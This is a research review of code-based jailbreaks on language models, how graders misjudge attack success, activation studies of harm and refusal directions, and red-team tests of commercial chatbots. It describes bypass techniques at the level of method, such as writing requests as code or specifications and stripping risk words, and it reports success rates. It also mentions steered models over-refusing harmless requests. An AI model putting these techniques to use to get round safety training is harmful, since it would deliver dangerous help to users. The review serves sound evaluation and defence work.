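Ren and colleagues conclude that refusal gets weaker as the input moves away from natural language, as the theory of mismatched generalization predicts. The averages support this, but only Claude 2 and the two versions of GPT-4, three of the eight models, follow the pattern all the way. On GPT-3.5, Claude Instant and Code Llama, the version closest to prose already worked about nine times in ten, which left almost no room for an increase, and the success rate then fell. The researchers attribute the falls to weaker understanding of code. Smaller models often misread the most altered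 version and answered the wrong question. Because an attack can fail when the model misreads the request as well as when it refuses, the success rate alone is a poor measure of how far safety training reaches.

The version closest to prose leaves the request as a readable English sentence inside the program, so the model does not have to decode anything. GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant still complied in about nine cases out of ten. For these two models, at least, disguise cannot explain the compliance, and a tendency to complete unfinished programs is a more likely cause.

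#### Tests that changed one part of the program

Ren and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on 50 of the requests, chosen to avoid duplicates. These are closer to controlled comparisons than the main results. One used the intermediate version of the attack and included a plain-prose baseline for two models, the later GPT-4 and Claude 2.

| What the model received | GPT-4 (November 2023) | Claude 2 |
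|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Plain request with a harmless sorting program in front | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Request as code | 16 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Request as code with the same sorting program in front | 21 of 50 | 27 of 50 |

Placing code next to a harmful request made no difference, which also rules out the added length of the sorting program as a cause. The success rate rose only when the request was part of the program, and it rose further with more code. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that training on code gives models a bias towards completing programs that outweighs caution. The increase from adding more code is only five responses for GPT-4, so that result is less certain than the others.

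Another experiment kept the program but replaced one working part with an English comment describing the same step. In the version closest to prose, the comment lowered the success rate from 24% to 2% on Claude 2, from 12% to 2% on GPT-4 and from 92% to 60% on Claude Instant. On GPT-3.5, the rate rose from 90% to 94%. GPT-4 and Claude 2 often replaced the harmful task in the commented program with a harmless one and completed that. When a comment described the form of the answer instead, the rate fell on all four models, most on Claude Instant, from 92% to 42%.

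This is the best evidence in the paper that form has an effect of its own. The harmful sentence, the subject, the number of messages and the apparent purpose stayed the same, and only the way of stating one step changed. The size of the effect varies a good deal, though. In the intermediate version, the comment describing the task lowered GPT-4's figure from 32% to 4% but Claude 2's only from 36% to 34%.

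#### Common and rare programming languages

If safety training covers code thinly, it might cover rare programming languages least. Ren and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 translate the version closest to prose from Python into C++ and Go. Go makes up a much smaller share of public code collections than Python or C++. The attack's success rate rose from 24% in Python to 74% in Go on Claude 2, and from 12% to 40% on the later version of GPT-4.

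The Claude 2 results for C++ do not fit the rarity explanation well. C++ is a common language, yet the attack succeeded 72% of the time in it, almost as often as in Go, so nearly all of the increase came from leaving Python. GPT-4 fits the explanation better, with a 16% success rate in C++. GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant cannot be used to test it, because the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time in every language. The evidence that rarity matters therefore comes only from GPT-4 and 50 requests, and the public collections may not match what OpenAI trained the model on.

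The comparison between Llama 2 70B and Code Llama 70B, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code, has a similar weakness. For the version closest to prose, the success rate was 93% on Code Llama and 40% on Llama 2. For the intermediate version, the rates were 93% and 90%, so the extra training on code seems to have mattered much less once the request looked less like a sentence.

### Requests for harmful software

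Two benchmarks from 2025 cover more models, but their requests concern software. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced MalwareBench, a set of 320 hand-written requests for malicious programs. They used another language model to rewrite each request with each of 11 jailbreak methods, then sent the resulting 3,520 prompts to 29 models. One method, code injection, comes from Kang and colleagues. Most of the others use prose, ciphers or pictures made of characters.

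The paper's abstract gives an average refusal rate of 61% for the original requests and 40% under attack. In the detailed results, the average under attack is 50%, and only 12 of the 29 models have results for the original requests. Those 12 models refused an average of 61% of the original requests and 53% of the attack prompts, so the drop for the same set of models is about 8 percentage points, compared with 21 in the abstract.

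The 11 methods produced very different results, which can't be seen from their average. The results below are for plain requests, code injection and the strongest prose method on the same 12 models.

| Form of the request | Average refusal rate, 12 models |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 61% |
| Code injection | 37% |
| Prose with the malicious words replaced by harmless ones | 34% |

Putting the request in code lowered refusal by 24 points, and carefully rewording it in ordinary English lowered refusal slightly more. The comparison is not quite fair to code, because replacing the malicious words removes much of the evidence of bad intent. Some of the reworded requests could come from an honest system administrator, so a model that answers one may be judging reasonably, whereas a request split into pieces still has its original meaning once the model joins them.

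The effect of code injection also varied between models. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, refused 54% of the plain requests but only 8% of those written as code. OpenAI's o1-preview refused 70% of the plain requests and 81% of the code versions. Llama 3.3 70B also refused the code versions slightly more often, while the refusal rate fell for the other ten models. A developer can evidently train a model so that simply rewriting a request as code doesn't help an attacker, although it is unclear from the data what OpenAI did differently.

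Code Llama 70B was among the most vulnerable models in CodeAttack, where attacks on it succeeded 82% to 93% of the time. In MalwareBench, however, it refused 73% of the code-injection prompts, the third-highest rate among the 29 models. The two studies used different request topics, attacks and graders, and any of these could explain the different results.

Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025), in *Code Red!*, did not use jailbreaks at all. Their benchmark, Hammurabi's Code, consists of 509 harmful requests about software, divided into copyright infringement, malware, and other unfair or dangerous uses. They sent the requests to 70 models and sorted the responses into four classes:

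- a refusal;
- a refusal with some harmless information;
- an answer with a warning;
- a plain answer.

They counted both kinds of answer as harmful because a user can ignore a warning. Three people labelled 1,000 responses, and a program trained on those labels classified the rest.

Models mostly gave harmless information in response to copyright requests, and mostly refused malware requests or answered them with a warning. They answered requests about remote access tools, watermark removal and attacks on machine-learning models about half the time. Remote access tools have many legitimate uses, which may be why models were less cautious about them. The three models specialised for code behaved much like the general ones. Larger models answered harmful requests somewhat less often, with a correlation of −0.27 between size and plain answers, but this may be because large companies spend more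 on safety training.

Hammurabi's Code measures how models treat a harmful subject. It can't show the effect of writing requests as code, because its requests have no matching versions in another form. MalwareBench varies the form of each request, but all its requests ask for programs. Comparing either benchmark's results with those for AdvBench, where most requests have nothing to do with programming, changes both subject and form, so it can't separate their effects. *RedCode* (2024), a benchmark for coding agents, has the same problem when it contrasts low refusal rates on its own malware tasks with refusals of plain-language requests in earlier benchmarks.

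A result for 2026 models points in the opposite direction from CodeAttack. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that four models from Anthropic and Google gave 8 harmful responses in 816 attempts when the request came as a single code-repair task, the same number as in plain chat. The task was simpler than CodeAttack's programs, so newer models might still be vulnerable to those. But it is no longer safe to assume that writing a request as code will get it past a leading model's refusals.

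### How the grader changes the result

Kang and colleagues counted a success when no safeguard reacted, while Kumar and Maple counted one only when a response was specific, usable and did what the request asked. Such standards can give opposite results for the same response. Suppose a model has been trained to refuse bread recipes, and under some attack it responds, "Certainly! Mix the ingredients, let the dough rest and bake it until done." A grader that looks for refusals will count this as a success, even though the response lacks the quantities, times and temperatures a baker needs.

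Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a benchmark around this problem. It has 313 forbidden requests with answers that a person can check, and a grader that asks a language model for three judgements. They combine into

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader rates how specific and how convincing the response is from 1 to 5, and these ratings are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the bread answer got 1 out of 5 for being specific and 3 out of 5 for being convincing, the rescaled values would be 0 and 0.5 and the score would be 0.25. A grader that counts every non-refusal would give it 1.

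Souly and colleagues tested which graders agree with people by paying five labellers to rate 1,361 responses. The responses came from four models under 17 attacks, including some from Kang and colleagues' work. The table gives the average difference between each grader's score and the human score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Grader | Average difference from human score |
|---|---|
| Search for phrases of refusal | +0.48 |
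| Language model asked whether the response is a refusal | +0.35 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the response is | +0.21 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 |
| HarmBench, a model trained to recognise harmful behaviour | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | +0.01 |

The search for refusal phrases overrated the responses by almost half the scale. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of the attacks also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), so the attacks it ranked strongest tended to be those that people found weakest. The correlation for StrongREJECT's rubric was +0.85. Some of this advantage may come from the test's design, since the same team wrote the rubric and the labellers' instructions, but HarmBench, which came from other researchers, did almost as well.

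Ren and colleagues took their grading method from the same study as the GPT-4 grader in the table, so their success rates may be somewhat too high. But they extracted the answer from the completed program before grading it, and their 95% agreement with human judgement suggests that this version worked better on their data.

Li and colleagues had three language models grade the same MalwareBench responses, and the average refusal rate was 41% according to Llama 3.3, 45% according to GPT-4o and 63% according to GPT-4o-mini. The 22-point gap between the highest and lowest rates is about as large as the effect of code injection in the same study. Much of the disagreement concerns responses that are neither refusals nor answers. CodeGen, a small model that often wrote irrelevant text, had a refusal rate of 40%, 43% or 81% depending on the grader. In a check on 300 responses, GPT-4o matched human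 experts 90% of the time on whether the model had refused, but only 68% on both refusal and quality.

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six graders on 330 responses that earlier researchers had collected from GPT-4o mini. The responses came from eight attacks, including CodeAttack and another code-based method. None was an outright refusal, and all 330 were successes by the most lenient standard, but human labellers judged 73 (22%) to be successes.

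A grader can also get the total nearly right while misjudging many of the individual responses. The grader from JailbreakBench, a popular benchmark, accepted about 85 of the 330 responses, close to the human count. But Mu's figures imply that people had rejected about 30 of those 85 and accepted about 18 that the grader rejected. JADES, the most accurate of the six graders, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It accepted 4% of the responses that people had rejected.

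#### Answers that get worse under attack

Lenient grading is more misleading if the attacks that stop a model from refusing also make its answers worse. Souly and colleagues suspected that they do, and tested this in two ways. They applied 37 attacks to requests for Dolphin, a model trained to comply with everything, so any fall in its scores had to come from worse answers. They also applied the attacks to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the attacks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to lower the quality of the answers most. They noticed this especially in attacks that put the request in an unusual encoding.

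Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy models lose under attack, using questions with known answers. They trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics and biology, used eight attacks to get past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were correct. All of the attacks got past the refusals of the models trained not to do mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. They call this loss the jailbreak tax. The 92% drop is the worst case, so it should not be used to discount reported success rates in general. Still, an attacker who wants working instructions would gain little from an attack that reduces accuracy that much.

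There is reason to expect such a loss when the request is code, because the model has to work out the request from the program and fit its answer into the program's structure. In CodeAttack, for example, some smaller models answered the wrong question. CodeCrash found that models make mistakes about what code computes even when the code is harmless. The loss may be close to zero for a strong model that only has to join a few strings.

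Lenient grading exaggerates the difference between prose and code. A harmful request in prose usually gets a clear refusal, which every grader recognises. The code version more often gets a partial or confused response, which only a lenient grader counts as harmful. Leniency therefore raises the measured rate of harmful responses more for code than for prose.

### What a clean experiment would hold constant

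The subject of the requests is the most obvious variable to control. In MalwareBench, models refused 71% of the attack prompts about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, but only 38% of those about stealing information. If the prose and code requests differed even slightly in their mix of subjects, the resulting difference in refusals could be mistaken for an effect of form. The remedy is to write every request in both forms, as Kang and colleagues did, and to include many subjects unrelated to software.

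Comparisons of prose and code also need to control for length and detail. Li and colleagues divided their plain requests into rough and detailed ones, and the 12 models refused 47% of the rough requests and 67% of the detailed ones. Models may comply more or less often with a code version that spells out its steps simply because it contains more detail. The sorting program in Ren and colleagues' experiment controlled for added text but not for added instructions.

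The prose and code versions of a request should be tested over the same number of turns. A longer conversation gives the model more chances to refuse, but it also gives the user more chances to lead up to the request. The number of attempts should also match, so researchers who revise the code prompts until they work should spend as much effort revising the prose.

The purpose of the request is the hardest feature to match between the two versions, because code tends to imply one. A program to complete or repair looks like work, which a bare question does not, so the prose version should mention the same purpose. For a harmless request such as a rye bread recipe, the code version might be an unfinished program with four places for the steps. The prose version would be a paragraph of similar length that describes the same piece of work, includes the same request and asks for four numbered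 steps. A short plain question would be a further baseline, used to separate the effect of code from the effect of everything else in the longer prompts.

With each request in both forms, the analysis is simple. Let n be the number of requests, b the number that the model refuses in prose and answers in code, and c the number that it answers in prose and refuses in code. Then

effect of code = (b − c) / n

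with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. If a model is tested on 300 requests and b is 45 and c is 15, code raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 15. An experiment of this size could detect a moderate effect, which the 12 blocked scenarios of 2023 could not.

Graders should see only the content of each answer, without the surrounding program or paragraph, so that they cannot tell whether the request was in prose or code. Researchers should also test harmless questions with known answers in both forms. If a model solves 90% of arithmetic problems in prose but only 60% in code, part of any low score on harmful requests in code may reflect confusion rather than refusal.

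## What happens inside the model

Comparing a model's responses to the same request in prose and in code can show that form matters, but not at which step the refusal fails. A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway, and the response can look the same in both cases. Researchers with a copy of the model can look for the difference in the numbers it computes while processing the request.

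### Activations, directions and scores

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it holds a list of usually several thousand numbers for every token and updates that list using the lists for earlier tokens. These numbers are the model's activations. A list of d numbers is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers can describe the model's internal state in terms of distances and directions.

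To find how a model represents some property, they run it on one set of prompts that have the property and another set that do not. They record the activations at the same layer and the same place in each prompt, average each set, and subtract:

v = mean(activations with the property) − mean(activations without it)

They usually rescale v to a length of 1. A new prompt with activations h then gets a score, which is the dot product of h and v:

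score = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token and a researcher wanted a direction for cooking. Two questions about bread have activations (4, 6) and (6, 6), with a mean of (5, 6). Two questions about gardening have activations (1, 2) and (3, 2), with a mean of (2, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

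| Prompt | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bread question 1 | (4, 6) | 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2 |
| Bread question 2 | (6, 6) | 8.4 |
| Gardening question 1 | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Gardening question 2 | (3, 2) | 3.4 |
| New prompt A | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| New prompt B | (8, 2) | 6.4 |

The midpoint between the two groups' average scores is 5.3, so both new prompts fall on the cooking side. They are as far apart as the average bread question and the average gardening question, but they have the same score because the score doesn't measure differences at right angles to the direction. Many studies use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and so runs from −1 to 1.

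A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum, much like the score above, and converts it into a probability. Its accuracy depends on the layer. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), the accuracy of a probe for harmful content ranged from 76% in the early layers to 93% in later ones.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model, which means they change its activations while it is running, for example by adding a direction to them, and see whether its behaviour changes.

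### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied these methods to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the tokens between the user's message and the model's response. They tried every layer and kept the direction that most affected refusal on a separate set of prompts.

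When Arditi and colleagues added this direction to the models' activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers suppressed the direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Both interventions changed the models' behaviour, so the direction must help cause refusal.

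Later work has found more than one direction for refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises experiments in which Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions, each able to control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because the model lacks an ability or the question lacks detail. These directions differed, although those for safety and content policy were relatively similar. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. A single direction therefore seems to summarise well how close a model is to refusing, without fully describing how refusal works.

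### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests, which the models mostly refused, with harmless ones, which they mostly answered. This comparison cannot distinguish a direction for harm from a direction for refusal. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

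One study compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token before the response, which belongs to a marker that closes the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, the activations for harmful requests that a model answered mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. Just before the response, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the activations mainly reflect whether the request is harmful at the end of the instruction, and whether the model will refuse it a few tokens later.

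Zhao and colleagues then tested the separation by steering. After each instruction, they asked the model whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". Steering along the harm direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

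The two directions clearly have different effects. The test is less informative about whether the refusal direction also affects the model's judgement of harm, because refusals often begin with "No". Steering towards refusal could make that word more likely whatever the model's judgement, which could hide a change in that judgement.

They also measured three kinds of jailbreak: nonsense suffixes found by computer search, persuasive rewording, and templates that an attacker fills in with a request. Suffixes and templates generally lowered the refusal score, while the harm score often stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes moved the harm score to the harmless side. The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks that a detector using only the harm score classified as harmful.

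| Model | Suffixes | Persuasion | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75% | 54% |

So a model can answer a request that it represents internally as harmful, but how often this happens depends on the attack and the model. None of the three attacks used code.

Other methods show a similar separation. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) splits activations into many small features. Features linked to refusal became much weaker under successful jailbreaks, while those linked to harm behaved differently in the two models tested. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) examined models that take both images and text. The main axis of variation in these models separated harmful inputs from harmless ones, and the next separated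 refusals from successful jailbreaks.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) looked at how recognition leads to refusal when a request comes in a role-play frame. It also found that two combinations of role-play elements had almost equal refusal rates, 23.6% and 23.7%, but produced harmful answers 50.5% and 65.8% of the time. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a low refusal rate how much harmful help a model will give.

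A score that researchers label "harm" may also partly measure refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested this on models that refine a whole response in stages instead of writing it from left to right. The results mostly supported a harm signal separate from refusal, but a tenth of the harmless requests that the model refused got harm scores of about 0.92 or more. For these requests, the classifier may have detected the coming refusal.

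### Two hypotheses about requests written as code

If a model recognises harm and refuses in separate steps, a harmful request written as code could get past its safety training in two ways. The model may not recognise the harm, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. These two explanations predict different scores.

| Case | Harm score at the end of the request | Refusal score before the response | Harm score during the answer |
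|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request, refused | High | High | No harmful answer |
| Code request, harm not recognised | Near harmless | Near harmless | Low, or rising as the answer spells out the content |
| Code request, harm recognised | High | Low | High |

The two explanations also predict different results from steering. If the model has not recognised the harm, raising its harm score should bring back some refusals. If the score is already high, raising it further should do much less, and a developer would need to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal.

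Mismatched generalization most naturally explains a model that fails to recognise harm, and competing objectives a model that recognises harm and still answers. The match is loose, because mismatched generalization could also explain the second case if safety training left the model able to recognise harmful code but did not teach it to refuse.

Both hypotheses could apply to payload splitting, one after the other. The harm score might be low while the request is in pieces, then rise once the model has written out the whole sentence, which is too late to cause a refusal.

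### Measurements on requests written as code

Researchers have published few measurements of what happens inside models when they process harmful requests written as code. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant ones in *HARC*, which compares three jailbreaks, including CodeAttack. They derived harm and refusal directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then used them to score successful jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They also derived a second set of directions from activations during the first 32 tokens of a response. The table summarises the results for Llama.

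| Prompt | Harm score before the response | Refusal score before the response | Both scores during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Role play | High | Low | High |
| Rewording by another language model | Below harmless prompts | Raised | High |
| CodeAttack | Near harmless prompts | Near harmless prompts | Moderate |

On both models, CodeAttack prompts scored much like harmless ones before the response, which fits the hypothesis that the models fail to recognize the requests as harmful. Role play on Llama fits the other hypothesis, so the two kinds of jailbreak seem to work differently even on the same model.

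The evidence from the answers is less clear. Chua and colleagues report that CodeAttack answers scored higher for harm than harmless answers, and conclude that the models partly detected the harm in what they were writing. But when discussing the limits of their method, they say the models treat CodeAttack as fully benign throughout. Either way, the signal was weaker for CodeAttack than for the other attacks.

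Their measurements also show that these scores do not determine what a model will do. On Llama, the reworded requests had a raised refusal score, yet the model answered them. All the jailbreak prompts in the comparison had succeeded, so the comparison can't show whether a CodeAttack prompt with a higher harm score is more likely to fail.

A training experiment gives some further support. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the models so that harm and refusal would rise together, which should help only if there is already some harm signal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of the rewording attack fell from 47% to 6%, while CodeAttack's fell only from 35% to 29%. On Qwen, the rewording attack's rate fell from 75% to 14% and CodeAttack's from 42% to 34%. But on Llama 3.1 70B, CodeAttack's rate fell from 69% to 24%. The larger model may have had more of a harm signal for the training to strengthen.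 The training also included ordinary examples of refusal, so the link between the directions may not explain all of the change.

In *SpecCloak*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests for malicious software as engineering specifications. They used 104 tasks and five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, wrote each request with and without words that signal a risk, and measured the average refusal rates.

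| Form of the request | Risk words kept | Risk words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 94% | 50% |
| Engineering specification | 2% | 1% |

Hiding the obvious risk words explains only part of the effect, because the models hardly ever refused a specification that still contained them. The specifications also differed from the prose requests in length, detail and implied role, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of form. Some responses that weren't refusals contained no useful code. Mistral, for example, refused none of the specifications without risk words, but 53 of its 104 responses were degenerate text.

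To see what had changed inside the models, Chen and colleagues used harmless programming tasks to build a direction in the models' activations. They asked a model to write, copy, explain or review the same function. The direction separated tasks that call for code from tasks that call for an explanation. In all five models, harmful requests scored higher on this direction when they were written as specifications.

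In a control on harmless tasks, asking for code alone, without an explanation, raised the cosine score by 0.17 to 0.49, while changing the layout from prose to separate fields moved it by at most 0.025. The direction therefore mainly reflects the kind of output requested. This fits Ren and colleagues' suggestion that models have a bias towards completing programs, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the shift causes the fall in refusals.

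They did not measure recognition of harm separately, so their results do not favor either hypothesis. Their measurements of overall distance do show why a score close to that of harmless prompts should be interpreted with care. In Qwen3 8B, specifications without risk words were 951 units from the average harmless prose request, while plain harmful requests were 715 units from it. Chua and colleagues found that CodeAttack scores near harmless prompts, but it could still lie at a similar distance from them, just as prompts A and B in the cooking example had equal scores but lay far apart.

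A harm score might also be low because the model represents harm differently in code than in plain English, which researchers usually use to derive the direction. They could check this by adding Zhao and colleagues' question about harm after a request written as code. If the model answered that the request could cause harm while its harm score stayed low, the direction would have missed harm that the model had detected.

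### Detecting jailbreaks from activations

A detector can work even if we don't know which hypothesis is right, as long as jailbreaks leave a recognisable pattern. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) looked for such a pattern in eight open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Three were only pretrained, three also had instruction training, and one was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. The eighth, Mamba 2.8B, has a different architecture.

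Kadali and Papalexakis recorded activations for a labelled collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts and arranged them in a three-way table of prompts, token positions and activation values. They used tensor decomposition to reduce this table to 20 underlying patterns. This gave each prompt 20 numbers, one for the strength of each pattern in it, and a simple classifier used them to predict whether the prompt was a jailbreak. They repeated this at every layer.

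The reported F1 scores are consistently high, and the classifier already separates jailbreaks from other prompts well in early layers. The F1 score combines the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks with the share of jailbreaks that the classifier flags. The scores are plotted layer by layer, and no overall detection rate is given.

The figures of 78% and 94% in the paper's abstract come from a test of a defence. Kadali and Papalexakis used the classifier to choose which layers the version of Llama without refusals should skip. Skipping them stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the responses to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. They counted a jailbreak as stopped if the output was incoherent, so some of the 78 may be cases in which the model broke down instead of responding safely.

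The jailbreaks Kadali and Papalexakis studied were mostly role play, invented personas and direct instructions to ignore safety rules. They do not list code or encoded text among them, and they left out attacks found by automated search. Their results therefore provide little evidence about programming-logic manipulation.

There is also reason to doubt that the classifier detects harm, because it worked on models that had only been pretrained and so had no safety training to bypass. It may have learned the recognisable style that persona prompts tend to share, which a harmful request written as an ordinary programming task would lack. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where the two kinds of prompt separate well does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

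### Transfer to unfamiliar forms

Tests on ciphers can partly substitute for the missing tests on code, since ciphers also change the form of a request while keeping its meaning. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes to detect conversations about chemical, biological and similar weapons. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to versions of the models fine-tuned on new character-level ciphers. The probes achieved an AUROC of up to 98.85%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

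*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for a probe trained on plain text, which had limited success on ciphers it had not seen. Accuracy improved as the training data covered more families of cipher, with a large gain from the first. The two results could both hold if transfer depends on the probe's training examples as well as the model's ability to read the cipher. If so, a probe for code would need to be tested on programming styles absent from its training data.

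A probe's scores can even reverse in meaning when it is used in a new setting. *MIRAGE* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish encoded text from harmless requests, then applied it to agents that can hand work over to tools. Attacks scored 0.11 on average and harmless tasks 0.62. One explanation is that the agent planned to let a tool do the encoding, so its activations showed little sign of it. The scores still separated the two groups, but the original rule of treating high scores as dangerous would have flagged the harmless tasks instead of the attacks.

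Most of this evidence comes from small models because outside researchers can read activations only when a developer releases the model itself. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, and Chua and colleagues repeated part of their work at about that size, but the measurements on code come mainly from models with 7 or 8 billion. Kumar and Maple found that four commercial models resisted a simple code-repair request at least as well as plain chat. This suggests that recognition, refusal or both may work differently in those models, but only tests inside them could show which.

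## Red-team tests of chatbots

Most people use large commercial chatbots, which outsiders can test only by sending prompts and judging the responses. The popular claim that programming-logic manipulation works on most leading chatbots comes from such tests by Adversa AI, the security firm that named the technique.

### Adversa AI's tests

In April 2024, Adversa AI tested four jailbreaks, one from each of its three approaches and one that combined approaches, on seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Bing and Mistral's Le Chat. The programming jailbreak asked the chatbot to turn its answer into a database query. It worked on ChatGPT, Le Chat, Gemini and Grok.

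In February 2025, Adversa AI ran a similar test on seven newer models, chosen because they reason before they answer. They were OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (which the firm was not sure belonged in the group), an experimental version of Gemini, and the Chinese models DeepSeek R1, Qwen 2.5 Max and Kimi 1.5. The table shows how many of the seven models each jailbreak worked on. The 2025 article gives one set of figures in its text and another in its summary table.

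| Approach | April 2024 | February 2025, text | February 2025, summary table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Programming | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AI logic | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Combination | 6, one of them partly | 4 | 4 |

According to the article's text, only DeepSeek and Qwen failed the programming test, but the summary table also lists Gemini and Kimi. The same part of the article shows a successful attack on Gemini that took two requests. The firm may have counted only immediate successes in the text, but it doesn't explain the difference. The programming jailbreak worked on four models in 2024, so that number either halved, according to the text, or stayed the same, according to the table.

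In the 2025 summary table, every model that failed the programming test also failed the linguistic and combined tests, while the two OpenAI models and Claude passed every test. In these results, the developer mattered far more than the type of attack.

The 2024 results look better for code, but the approaches differed in subject as well as form. Adversa's linguistic test asked about making a bomb, while its programming test asked about extracting an illegal drug. The attacks also differed in how well known they were. For the AI logic approach, Adversa used a famous published attack and suggested that its fame was why every chatbot stopped it. When the firm switched to a more recent attack in 2025, the approach went from no successes to three or four. Adversa invented the programming jailbreak itself, so developers had probably had less chance to train against it.

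Adversa's standard for success was also lenient. The firm counted Gemini's 2024 response as a success because it contained some information and was not a refusal. The chatbots did not all face the same test, because Grok had answered the bomb question without any jailbreak and the testers asked it other questions instead. In the programming test, they needed several follow-up requests to get what they wanted from Grok.

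Adversa AI published *Grok 3 Jailbreak and AI Red Teaming* two weeks after the 2025 comparison. The firm reported that every approach, including the programming one, worked on xAI's new model, but it did not say how many attempts it made and tested no other model alongside it. Adversa sells red-teaming services, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but it warned in both comparisons that the tests were not exhaustive.

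### What a few attempts can show

Adversa asked roughly one question per approach and model. If a jailbreak worked on a model more than 95% of the time, the model would refuse a single attempt less than 5% of the time. One refusal therefore rules out only success rates above 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that refused Adversa's programming jailbreak once might still answer it 90% of the time. By the same reasoning, one success rules out only rates below 5%.

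Single attempts are even less useful for comparing models. If a jailbreak works half the time on each of two models, one attempt on each will make one model look vulnerable and the other look safe half the time.

More attempts narrow the range quickly. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, if the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with n failures:

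p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even pooled across models, Adversa's results don't show which approach works better. In April 2024, ChatGPT and Gemini failed the programming test but passed the linguistic one, and no chatbot did the reverse. If the two jailbreaks were equally effective, two such differences would still point the same way half the time. The seven chatbots were not a random sample, and even if they had been, four successes in seven would be consistent with a jailbreak that works on anywhere from 18% to 90% of all chatbots.

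Adversa's tests show that a code-based jailbreak got some kind of answer from several well-known chatbots in 2024 and 2025, but not how often it worked or whether it worked better than other approaches.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran a far larger test for FAR.AI, a research non-profit. They built attacks out of 67 techniques, most adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Each attack has a core strategy that carries the harmful request. It may also have additions such as a persona or invented earlier messages, one transformation such as an encoding, and a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can form more than 100 million attacks.

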